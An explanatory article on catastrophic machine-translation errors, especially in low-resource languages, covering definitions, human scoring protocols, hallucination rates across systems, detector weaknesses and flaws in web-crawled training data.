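# Catastrophic translation errors in low-resource languages and how to detect them

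## What is a catastrophic translation error?

A catastrophic translation error is a machine translation mistake that could seriously mislead the reader. The translation may reverse the meaning of the source, invent or omit information, or be in the wrong language. The error can affect a single word in an otherwise good sentence or the whole sentence. Most machine translation mistakes are smaller, such as clumsy word order or an odd synonym, and readers can still understand the text. Much of the research on catastrophic errors concerns low-resource languages, which have little text for translation systems to learn from. The open questions are whether the worst errors occur mostly in those languages, and which checks catch them before someone acts on the translation.

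One such error led to an arrest. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit, captioned with a morning greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the police took the picture and caption as a threat and arrested him. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police realised their mistake while questioning him and released him after a few hours. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest to the Times of Israel (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*).

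It is unclear why the software failed. According to Magid, the greeting and "hurt them" differ by a single letter. Readers who commented on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested other causes, including confusion with the verb "slaughter" and an obscure dictionary sense of the word, "to attack by morning". One suspected that the greeting belongs to spoken Arabic and rarely appears in the kind of text the software had learned from. This guess is reasonable, because a language can have plenty of formal text but very little of what people write under their photographs. Arabic is a well-resourced language. It is an official language of the United Nations, whose documents alone supply millions of translated sentences. The case also shows that catastrophic errors happen in well-resourced languages, so we would need error rates, rather than anecdotes, to show that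 they are more common in low-resource ones.

### How software produces a translation

A modern translation system is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters engineers fit to examples. It produces a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes as input the source sentence and the tokens it has already produced, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a source *x* and a translation with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

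P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The software picks a probable token, appends it, and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it picks an end-of-text marker. Many systems extend several candidate translations in parallel and keep the most probable one.

Every factor in that product depends on the source and the words generated so far. Nothing in the loop compares the finished sentence with the source. When the source has little influence on the probabilities, the words so far are still enough to produce a grammatical continuation, so a translation can read well and be wrong. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for every later word.

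Conventional translation systems are trained on parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) reports that M2M-100, a widely studied family of these systems, was trained on 7.5 billion sentences crawled from the web and covers 100 languages. Large language models such as ChatGPT also produce text token by token, with the source sentence in the prompt, but they need no parallel data. They are trained mostly on ordinary text in single languages, weighted heavily towards English.

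A language is low-resource when little text exists in it, especially parallel data. Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, are clear cases, but there is no standard cut-off. The label fits pairs of languages better than single languages, because two languages can each have a large literature but few texts translated directly between them.

### Critical errors: the WMT 2021 definition

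The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same data. In 2021 it added a task on detecting the most harmful errors. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) defines a critical error as a departure from the source's meaning that misleads and may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial consequences.

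They list three ways such an error can occur. In a mistranslation, critical content takes on a different meaning, stays in the source language or turns into gibberish. In a hallucination, the translation contains critical content that the source lacks. In a deletion, critical content from the source is missing. All three can cause the same harm. For instance, a translation can add an insult, omit one or change it into a different insult. The task covers only five categories of content. The examples here are invented and show the faulty translation put back into English.

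| Category | Source | What the translation means |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Your cousin is a stubborn man. | Your cousin is a filthy pig. |
| Health or safety | Keep the heater away from the curtains. | Keep the heater against the curtains. |
| Named entities | Send the form to the office in Lagos. | Send the form to the office in the lakes. |
| Sentiment or negation | The committee did not approve the loan. | The committee approved the loan. |
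| Numbers and units | Your hearing is on 3 May. | Your hearing is on 8 May. |

A partly garbled name does not count as an error if the reader can still tell who or what it refers to, but replacing "possibly" with "with certainty" counts as a change of sentiment. Three professional translators marked each sentence, and a sentence was labeled "error" when at least two of them found a critical error in it. The translators were told to ignore all other errors, including critical ones outside the five categories.

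The Facebook greeting would qualify easily. The translation introduced violence that the source lacked, and the consequences were legal.

The organisers translated about 10,000 English comments by Wikipedia users into Czech, German, Japanese and Chinese, none of which is short of data. They then removed every sentence that most annotators considered unintelligible in the source or too full of errors in the translation, which left between 8,859 sentences (Chinese) and 9,878 (German). This filtering matters for the rest of the evidence because it removed most of the translations that failed as a whole, so the 2021 data consist of translations good enough for an annotator to point out what is wrong with them.

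### Hallucination and omission

Outside that task, researchers usually reserve the word "hallucination" for errors more drastic than an inserted swear word. Guerreiro and colleagues apply it to translations with content detached from the source, and they distinguish two forms. A detached hallucination is largely fluent but bears little or no relation to the source, as when "The clinic opens at eight" becomes "The band released its second album in March". An oscillatory hallucination repeats words or phrases without reason, as in "The clinic the clinic the clinic the clinic". A reader who knows only the target language will notice the repetition but has no way to tell that the sentence about the album is a mistranslation.

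Researchers also classify hallucinations by how they arise. Natural hallucinations occur on ordinary text. Hallucinations under perturbation occur when a tiny change to the source, such as a misspelling or a wrong capital letter, causes a system to hallucinate on a sentence it had translated decently. Researchers study this second kind partly because natural hallucinations are rare in clean text, at least for languages with plenty of data.

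Language models fail differently from conventional translation systems. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March 2023, most of its hallucinations were translations into the wrong language, text that continued past the end of the source, or failed attempts to translate.

The standard typology of translation errors, reproduced in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), defines an omission as content from the source that is missing from the translation. For example, "Boil the water before you give it to the child" becomes "Give the water to the child". The output is fluent and every word in it has support in the source, but following it may make the child ill. Omissions are also awkward for annotators because there is no wrong word to highlight.

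### How people score a translation

Three protocols produce nearly all the human judgements in this field, and they treat severe errors differently.

In direct assessment (DA), a person reads a segment, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and gives it one score from 0 to 100. In the guidelines that Specia and colleagues used, 0 to 10 means the translation is incorrect, 11 to 29 means a few keywords are right but the overall meaning is different, 30 to 50 means there are major mistakes, and 51 or above means the reader can understand the text. DA is quick, and any competent bilingual can do it, but the rater doesn't give a reason for the score.

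In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error and give it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed the version that WMT adopted, in which the penalty is usually 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. If a segment is too garbled to pick out individual errors, annotators mark it as a "non-translation" and it receives 25 points, the worst possible score.

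Many versions of MQM have a severity level, "critical", above "major". Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on context and they expected annotators to draw the line subjectively. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the scheme with a category for total failure and none for a single dangerous word. A missing "not" in a medicine leaflet carries a 5-point penalty, the same as a serious but harmless mistranslation in a film review.

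Error span annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the other two. Annotators highlight errors in the translation and mark each as minor or major, without categorizing them, and use a special tag for missing content. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared the protocols on English to German translation and found that annotators typically needed 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM. For low-resource languages, needing less expertise probably matters more than saving time, because MQM requires trained specialists and some languages may have none to hire.

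Examples from Kocmi and colleagues illustrate the scale. A German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" scored 70, although its verb means "entered" in the sense of typing something in. A translation of a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard scored 17 after it changed the chard to lard and the collards to cabbages.

### The WMT 2025 definition, and where the two part ways

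By 2025 WMT covered more languages, including Bhojpuri and Maasai, and a different kind of failure had become common. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) defines a catastrophic translation as one with a human ESA score below 10. The annotators' scale was labeled 0 for "broken", 33 for "flawed", 66 for "good" and 100 for "perfect", so a score below 10 means that a person considered the segment as a whole more or less worthless.

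Some of these segments were in the wrong language, dialect or script. Systems that should have written Egyptian Arabic often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Output that should have been Bhojpuri was a mixture of languages, and Serbian came out in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. For Maasai, annotators frequently marked the entire segment as one error, often because the text was a hallucination. For Czech to German and English to Italian, they mostly marked short, isolated spans.

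The greeting in the Facebook post would probably meet both definitions, but only because the mistranslated word was the whole segment. Two other examples show how the definitions differ.

Suppose a medicine leaflet says, "Adults may take two tablets every six hours with food, but must not take them with alcohol," and the translation is perfect except that "must not" has become "may". This is clearly a critical error by the 2021 definition, but it is unlikely to get an ESA score below 10, because nearly all of the sentence is right. Annotators seem to be forgiving even of obvious errors. To test their attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, so that "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". The average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6, which is still above the middle of the scale. Inattention explains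 some of this, since annotators highlighted the random words only 56% of the time, but a reversed "must not" is much harder to spot.

Suppose "The museum is closed on Mondays" is correctly translated into Serbian, but in Latin letters when the request was for Cyrillic. The meaning is unchanged, so this is not a critical error in the 2021 sense, but an annotator who treats the wrong script as a failed translation can still score it below 10. Serbs read both alphabets, so the output would hardly mislead anyone. The 2025 cut-off therefore misses some dangerous translations and includes some that are merely useless for the purpose, or even readable. A count of segments below 10 measures failed output, and only indirectly measures harm.

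A cut-off at 10 is also imprecise because human scores are noisy. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had two different professional translators score each English-to-Japanese translation, and the two scores differed by 20 points on average. Showing the annotators three translations side by side reduced the difference to 17. Those translations were mostly decent, though, and people may well agree more about broken ones.

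The share of segments scoring below 10 would also not measure quite the same thing in 2026 as in 2025. The 2026 edition of the scoring task compares automatic scores with scores from the contrastive version of ESA (WMT, 2026). This version allows scores only in steps of 5, so "below 10" means 0 or 5. Its lowest band, from 0 to 20, covers translations that violate the meaning and need complete retranslation.

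### Precision, recall and the base rate

Whichever definition applies, a detector should flag catastrophic translations and leave the others alone. Suppose a system produces 1,000 translations, of which 20 are catastrophic, and a detector catches three quarters of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 15 | 5 | 20 |
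| Acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all translations that are bad, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of bad translations that the detector flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Precision is the share of flagged translations that are bad (15 of 64, or 23%), so about three in four flagged translations are fine. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 36%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never flags anything would classify 980 of the 1,000 translations correctly, while this one classifies only 946 correctly.

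Precision and F1 depend heavily on the base rate. In the WMT 2021 training data, critical errors occur in 9% of the Japanese translations, 16% of the Chinese, 17% of the Czech and 28% of the German. Specia and colleagues say that such errors are normally rare, and attribute the high rates to the source material, user comments full of names and abuse. On 1,000 translations with the German rate, the invented detector would catch 210 of the 280 bad ones and raise 36 false alarms. The same detector's precision would rise from 23% to 85%, and its F1 from 36% to 80%.

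A detector that flags every translation has 100% recall, and its precision equals the base rate *b*, the share of translations that are bad. Its F1 is therefore 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*), which is about 4% when 2% of translations are bad and 75% when 60% are. An F1 of 75% could be an excellent result in a language with a 2% base rate but no better than flagging everything in one with a 60% base rate.

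## Do the worst errors really concentrate in languages with little data?

The worst errors do mostly concentrate in languages with little data, but how strongly depends on the system. In the M2M-100 models of 2020, hallucinations were hundreds of times more frequent in low-resource languages than in better-resourced ones. For the strongest models of late 2026, the average difference in quality between the two groups is only a few points on a 100-point scale, at least for languages with a standard test set. Small models still do badly in low-resource languages, and general-purpose models often fail completely when translating into languages outside the few hundred best-supported ones. These figures need some caution because the tools that count failures are least reliable in the languages where failures are most common.

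### Hallucination rates in 2023

The most detailed counts by resource level come from Guerreiro and colleagues (2023). They tested three sizes of M2M-100 and SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100. The test sentences came from FLORES-101, a set of Wikipedia sentences with human translations in 101 languages. The team paired 32 languages with English and translated both ways, which gave 16 low-resource directions, 38 mid-resource and 10 high-resource.

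The researchers counted hallucinations with two automatic detectors. For detached hallucinations, they used ALTI+, which computes from a network's internal activity how much each output word depended on the source rather than on the words already generated. They flagged translations in which the source contributed very little, using a threshold that only 0.02% of translations on high-resource benchmarks fell below. They then cleared any flagged translation that received a high score for matching the source from either of two other tools. For oscillatory hallucinations, they flagged a translation if its most frequent four-word sequence occurred at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source, unless the translation overlapped reasonably well with the human reference.

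The table gives the average hallucination rates. The figure in brackets is the rate for the median low-resource direction.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% | 0% |
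| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The large model's average rate was about 330 times higher in low-resource directions than in mid-resource ones. The cut-off exaggerates the contrast with high-resource directions, because it was chosen so that high-resource text would hardly ever trigger it. But the rates were also tiny in mid-resource directions under the same cut-off, so calibration can't account for much of the difference.

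The medians are far below the means, so "over 10%" doesn't describe a typical low-resource language. Half of the 16 low-resource directions had rates of 2.2% or less with the large model. For the average to reach 11.2%, the other half must have averaged at least 20%. Knowing only that a language is low-resource, you can't tell whether it might do moderately worse than a mid-resource one or fail on a fifth of its sentences. But even the median is more than 60 times the mid-resource average, so a few very bad languages don't fully explain the gap between the two groups.

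The types of hallucination also differed. Most in mid- and high-resource directions were oscillatory, while low-resource directions had a larger share of detached hallucinations, which are harder to notice. Toxic hallucinations, identified using lists of toxic words, appeared almost exclusively in low-resource languages. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained a word from these lists. The researchers traced the toxic hallucinations back to the training data.

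The pattern was similar for language pairs that don't include English. The test covered 25 pairs, such as Greek and Turkish, for which people have a practical need to translate directly. The three M2M models had average hallucination rates between 7% and 13% in the low-resource pairs. The medium model hallucinated on nearly half of the sentences in pairs with little or no parallel training data, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu.

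SMaLL100 had fewer parameters than any of the M2M models and learned from a small fraction of their data, yet its hallucination rate in low-resource languages was about a fifth of the large model's. Its developers had given every language pair an equal share of the training examples and made the part of the network that generates text much shallower. Scarce data therefore doesn't determine the hallucination rate by itself, and design choices can reduce it a lot. However, Guerreiro and colleagues caution that SMaLL100 stayed closer to the source without always producing better translations than the M2M models.

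### Translating into the language is harder than translating out of it

Studies that combine results for translation into and out of English understate the problem for some users and overstate it for others. Averaged over all resource levels, the small M2M model hallucinated on 6.2% of sentences when translating out of English and 1.8% when translating into it. For the medium model, the figures were 4.1% and 2.3%. More than 90% of the hallucinations in the wrong language occurred in translation out of English.

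Newer and much broader tests show the same pattern. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models that Meta built for more than 1,600 languages and compares them with existing ones. When systems translated English Bible text into 1,560 languages, many of the existing models produced output that did not even remotely resemble the target language, although they could often interpret text written in it. Meta's models did better, but they could also translate from more languages than they could translate into, with reported non-trivial quality from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200.

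These results probably overstate how well the systems translate. For many small languages, scripture is the main text that developers have for training, so a Bible test uses the kind of text the models were trained on most. A notice from a clinic or a school would be harder to translate.

Larger models may not fix the asymmetry either. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, trained models for Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Brazilian Amazon with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. They had about 14,500 sentence pairs, many from an official translation of Brazil's constitution. Doubling the model's size improved translation into Portuguese but made no difference to translation into Nheengatu on legal text or speech. The larger model was trained only once, so this is weak evidence at most.

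The direction of translation also determines who gets the bad translation. When an English-speaking doctor writes instructions for a patient who reads only Tamil, the system translates from English into Tamil, which is the worse direction, and neither the doctor nor the patient can check the result.

### The choice of languages and texts

Guerreiro and colleagues also ran a medical test on nine languages paired with English and, for comparison, reported the rates on Wikipedia text in just those directions. On the Wikipedia text, the large M2M model averaged 1.0% across the low-resource directions in this smaller group, against 11.2% across those in the full set. The model, the detectors and the kind of text were the same, so an average for "low-resource languages" can change by a factor of ten depending on which languages a researcher includes.

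The medical text itself, which consisted of papers and news about COVID-19, made little difference:

| M2M-100 model | Wikipedia | Medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Large | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Those are averages for the low-resource directions. Earlier studies had found more hallucinations in specialised text, but they used small models trained on only one kind of writing. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the billions of web sentences used to train M2M-100 already included medical language. Their result is reassuring only about hallucinations. Both detectors would miss a wrong dose in an otherwise faithful translation, and the same rate of hallucination does more damage in a hospital than in an encyclopedia.

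In other cases, the type of text can matter a great deal. When Carraro and colleagues added transcribed conversations to their training data, the chrF++ score on spoken Nheengatu rose by 24 to 27 points, while the scores on written text hardly changed. chrF++ compares the characters and words of a translation with those of a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. A team that had tested only on written sentences would have missed its system's failure on speech, and most test sets for small languages are written.

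### Maasai, Egyptian Arabic and Serbian at WMT 2025

WMT 2025 improves on the 2023 study in two ways. People scored the translations, with two separate judgements for most of them, and systems translated the same set of English documents into 13 languages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, say they deliberately made the test hard. For news, speech and social media, they kept the documents that a model predicted, from the source text alone, would be hardest to translate. They then aimed for segments of around 100 words.

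Annotators often marked whole segments as errors in Maasai but mostly short spans in Italian, although the source texts were the same English documents. Fussiness is unlikely to explain the difference, because an annotator who marks a hundred words as a single error has found nothing worth keeping in them.

It is less clear how often a user would run into such failures. Lavie and colleagues note that annotators scored only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. They pooled around 20 systems for each language and gave slight priority to small, openly available models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, beat the other models in 14 language pairs, so its users would probably have seen fewer broken translations than the pooled results suggest.

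Egyptian Arabic and Serbian, which have far more speakers than Maasai, also had many failed segments, because the output was in the wrong variety or script. The Arabic failures suggest that a lack of data does not explain all catastrophic errors.

Egyptian Arabic is a weaker counterexample than it looks. The task asked for Egyptian, which is mainly spoken, but the systems produced Standard Arabic, the variety used in most formal writing. Judged by the amount of text available in Egyptian, it is much closer to a low-resource language.

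Serbian is different, because text in both alphabets is plentiful. The systems could translate into Serbian but wrote it in Latin letters instead of the requested Cyrillic. The same output would have been in the right script for a second WMT 2025 track, scored only automatically, that asked for Serbian in Latin letters. Software can convert one alphabet to the other almost mechanically. So Serbian is evidence against the claim that failed output is confined to languages with little data, but only weak evidence against the claim about harm. Without the script errors, the remaining failures are more concentrated in low-resource languages.

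Spelling causes similar trouble in languages that have no settled standard. The Nheengatu sources that Carraro and colleagues collected use at least four spelling traditions, and words with two or more spellings make up 70% of the running text. Whichever spelling a system uses, some readers will find it unfamiliar, and an automatic comparison with a reference in another spelling will mark correct words as wrong. Some of the apparent failure in such languages therefore comes from disagreement about what a correct translation looks like.

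### Hallucinations in well-resourced languages

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects hallucinations by newer language models in translations from English into 11 well-resourced languages, including Arabic, Portuguese, Chinese and Vietnamese. Four commercial models each translated 370,000 sentences per language, producing about 16 million translations in total. Three other language models judged every translation, and professional linguists examined those that at least two of the three suspected of containing a hallucination. The linguists kept 5,435 cases, which make up the benchmark, so every sentence in it had already caused at least one model to hallucinate.

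Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate these sentences. Most of the models hallucinated on 33% to 58% of them, and one small translation model on 84%. Because of how the sentences were selected, these rates are far higher than the overall rates in languages as well supported as Japanese. The figure to compare with the 2023 rates is 5,435 in 16 million, or about one in 3,000. It is a minimum, since the judges will have missed some cases, and it uses a broader definition of hallucination that includes text left untranslated. Even so, it is similar to the large M2M model's rates in mid-resource languages and far below its rates in low-resource ones.

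Portuguese accounted for 1,025 of the cases and Chinese for 51, out of equal numbers of sentences, even though both languages have enormous amounts of text. This factor of 20 makes the errors harder to explain by the amount of data alone. It also means that a study comparing one low-resource language with one well-resourced language could find a difference of that size for reasons unrelated to data. The 2023 comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers dozens of languages and finds a much larger gap.

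Wu and colleagues also ran recent language models on older collections of hallucinations, including *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), which covers 18 translation directions with varying amounts of data. They found hallucination rates close to zero. Recent models can therefore often handle sentences that made the translation models of 2022 hallucinate, and the M2M rates shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

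An early sign of this came in 2023, when Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT on sentences with small perturbations such as misspellings. They couldn't apply ALTI+ to it because OpenAI gives outsiders no access to the model's internal activity. Under these perturbations, conventional models hallucinated more on low-resource languages, but ChatGPT hallucinated less, with a rate of 0.06% in low-resource languages and 0.18% in mid-resource ones. GPT-4, added in the published version, showed the same reversal. This is weak evidence against the concentration, however, because the test used only sentences that every system had translated acceptably before the perturbation, and only the best fifth of those. It therefore excluded sentences on which low-resource translation fails outright.

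### The strongest systems of 2026

A recent comparison of more than 30 systems shows how much the answer now depends on the model. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) tested them on FLORES-200, the successor to the Wikipedia set that Guerreiro and colleagues used. Two language models scored each translation from 0 to 100, using a human reference for comparison. The scores below are for translation to and from English.

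| System | 33 main languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (small open model) | 84.9 | 59.1 |
| Hy-MT2, 7 billion parameters | 90.0 | 38.8 |
| Hy-MT3, 7 billion parameters | 93.6 | 90.4 |

Claude and GPT, which both reasoned before answering, show almost no gap. The small Gemma model, the kind that might run offline on a phone, loses 26 points. Many speakers of low-resource languages live where internet connections are poor or expensive, so they may well depend on smaller models.

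The last two rows come closest to testing the cause. Hy-MT2 supported 38 languages, none of them among the 64. The team extended coverage to 102 languages for Hy-MT3, and the score rose by more than 50 points on the lower-resource group but by less than 4 on the main group. The team also changed other things between the two versions, but such a large jump in only one group points strongly to coverage. It also suggests that many "low-resource" failures occur because developers never trained the model on the language, even though enough text existed.

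However, averages like these are a poor way to detect catastrophic errors. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 1.3 points lower on the second group, which contains 128 directions. If just two of them failed outright while the rest matched the main languages, the average would fall by about the same amount. Speakers of an affected language would get nothing usable from a system with an average of 94. We can't tell from the average whether this has happened or whether all 64 languages are slightly worse.

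The judges become less reliable as the languages get rarer. The team scored everything again with a different language model as the judge. When GPT-6.1 Sol translated between Chinese and the main languages, the two sets of judges gave 94 and 91. For Mandarin paired with Tibetan, Uyghur, traditional-script Mongolian, Arabic-script Kazakh and Cantonese, they gave 92 and 72, so these translations are either nearly as good as those in the main languages or much worse, depending on the judge. Until people who read Tibetan and Uyghur check them, we can trust the claim that the best systems have closed the gap only for the languages on which the judges agree.

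Languages without a test set don't enter these averages. As of August 2026, according to Carraro and colleagues, Nheengatu was missing from Google Translate, the FLORES test sets and the 1,600 languages of Omnilingual MT. The WMT 2026 organisers began to cover harder cases by adding translation from English into Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia. The Tencent team left these three out when it calculated its WMT 2026 scores, so its average covers only the other 20 pairs. One team in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026) found that several small language models struggled to translate Ligurian, Friulan, Lombard, Sicilian, Sardinian and Venetian to or from Italian.

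### How weak detectors distort the comparison

A detector that works badly in low-resource languages can bias the comparison either way. It may miss failures, which makes these languages look safer than they are, or it may flag good translations, which makes the languages look worse than they are.

The 2023 study was exposed to the second risk. It cleared a flagged translation if either of two other tools rated it a good match for the source. Both tools are neural networks trained on text, and they may miss good matches in languages that were scarce in their training data. More false alarms would then remain in low-resource languages than in others. This seems unlikely to produce a several-hundredfold difference, but it could easily inflate the rates for individual languages.

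The first risk showed up in Nheengatu when Carraro and colleagues tried forcing their system to use the correct legal terms. Runaway repetition, a catastrophic error, became 3.2 to 4.8 times as frequent, but their main score, chrF++, barely changed. They had avoided the more sophisticated learned metrics because nobody had validated them for Nheengatu. A team without time to read the output would have considered the change a success.

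Weak detectors can also cause the errors they fail to detect. Developers now use language models as judges during training, and reward the translation system for output the judge rates highly. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe such a step in the training of Cohere's translation model in *North Small Translate*. It improved some scores but worsened translation in a few low-resource languages. They attribute this decline to the judge's weakness in those languages, and had to add another round of training to repair it.

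Human annotation avoids these problems, but it gives a system's error rate only if the samples are drawn at random from its output. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HAT*, had professional translators mark hallucinations in about 351,000 samples from 38 language pairs, with 8,000 to 10,000 per pair. That is enough to measure even fairly rare errors if the samples are random. If researchers pick samples because they look suspicious, as Wu and colleagues did for good reasons, the share of hallucinations among them depends on how they were picked. For a language such as Maasai, where whole segments fail often, a few hundred random translations and one competent reader would be enough for a usable estimate.

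## What is wrong with the training data?

Much of the text that developers collect for rare languages is in the wrong language, doesn't match its supposed translation, or came from an older translation system. The software that collects it makes small errors at every step. The resulting bad sentences are a tiny fraction of the data for German, which has hundreds of millions of good ones, but they can make up nearly all of the training data for a language with only a few thousand sentences on the web.

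### How sentence pairs come off the web

Few people write translations to train translation software, so developers mostly collect existing ones from the web. A crawler downloads pages by following links, and a classifier labels the language of each page or sentence. Matching software then looks for sentences in two languages that seem to mean the same thing, and a filter discards pairs that look bad.

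All of these steps work worst for languages with little text. A crawler finds only what people have put online, which can be a small and unrepresentative part of what exists. Yiddish, for example, has a large literature but a modest web presence. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a clean Yiddish corpus of 915 million words, 723 million of which came from scanned books.

For the matching step, many projects have used LASER, a neural network that turns a sentence in any language it supports into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The software pairs two sentences if their lists are much closer to each other than to the lists of other similar sentences. But LASER learned from translations, so it is weakest in languages that have few of them. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which draws on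 work with Luxembourgish, reports that sentence matching works remarkably well for large languages but much worse for small ones.

Developers also tune the filters on large languages. WikiMatrix is a collection of sentence pairs mined from Wikipedia in 85 languages. Its makers chose the cut-off for accepting a pair by training translation systems for a few combinations of English, German, French and Czech. The same cut-off may not suit Sinhala.

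### Language identification under a low base rate

The classifier that labels languages can ruin a corpus before any matching starts. Suppose a crawl contains one billion sentences, and a classifier finds 99% of the sentences in a given language but also wrongly gives that label to 0.1% of all other sentences. The table compares a language that makes up a tenth of the crawl with one that has 10,000 sentences.

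| | Common language | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the crawl | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly found | 99,000,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly added | 900,000 | 999,990 |
| Precision | 99% | 1% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. In general, if *x* is the language's share of the crawl, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* the share of other sentences it wrongly accepts, then

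precision = *xr* ÷ (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

For half of the rare-language corpus to be in the right language, the language classifier's false-positive rate, *f*, has to be about as small as the rare language's share of the crawled text, *x*. Here, that means the classifier can mislabel only about one in 100,000 sentences from other languages as the rare language.

In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google describe a language classifier that covered 224 languages and had a median F1 of 96.8% on test text. They ran it on about 100 billion web documents and kept a sentence only if its label matched the main language of its page. For 17 languages, they then asked people who spoke the language, or a close relative of it, to check samples. In the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language.

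Real classifiers also make systematic errors. Half of the supposed Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The classifier used short sequences of letters, and those in "essay" are common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Most of the "Chechen" was Russian typed with spaces between the letters. Even Cherokee, which has its own script, can be confused with English, because people decorate English text with Cherokee characters that resemble Latin letters.

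Caswell and colleagues raised the median to 71.2% with a larger neural classifier also trained on the noisy web text, but no single method worked for every language. In Bhojpuri, the new classifier raised the share of correct sentences from 4% to 83%, while filtering with word lists, which discards sentences with too few known Bhojpuri words, did nothing, presumably because related languages share so much vocabulary. In Oromo, word lists did better, reaching about 80% compared with 33% for the classifier. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, nothing they tried worked.

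Classifiers have improved since 2020, but less than their scores on clean text suggest. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular classifiers using 373,230 lines of real web text in 109 language varieties. Volunteers, mostly language researchers working on languages they speak, labeled the lines. GlotLID, the classifier with the widest coverage, had an average F1 of 96.5% on FLORES+, the current edition of the FLORES test set, but 68.6% on the web text. The two sets cover different languages, which may account for part of the drop.

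Across 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly accepted an average of 0.006% of the other sentences. Even that low rate would add 60,000 wrong sentences to the 9,900 right ones in the example above, for a precision of 14%. On a smaller sample from the same languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from 2025, reached an F1 of 70%, against 90% for GlotLID.

### What people found when they read the corpora

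Developers used to judge web corpora mainly by whether they improved results in a few large languages. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) instead had 51 volunteers read a random sample of 100 lines from each of 205 corpora. The corpora came from five public datasets, and each covered one language or language pair. The volunteers marked each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language, or not language at all. Correct lines included short phrases and boilerplate such as reference numbers.

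| Dataset | Contents | Correct, languages weighted equally | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Sentence pairs | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | Sentence pairs | 24% | 51% |
| ParaCrawl | Sentence pairs | 76% | 83% |
| mC4 | Single languages | 72% | 93% |
| OSCAR | Single languages | 87% | 99% |

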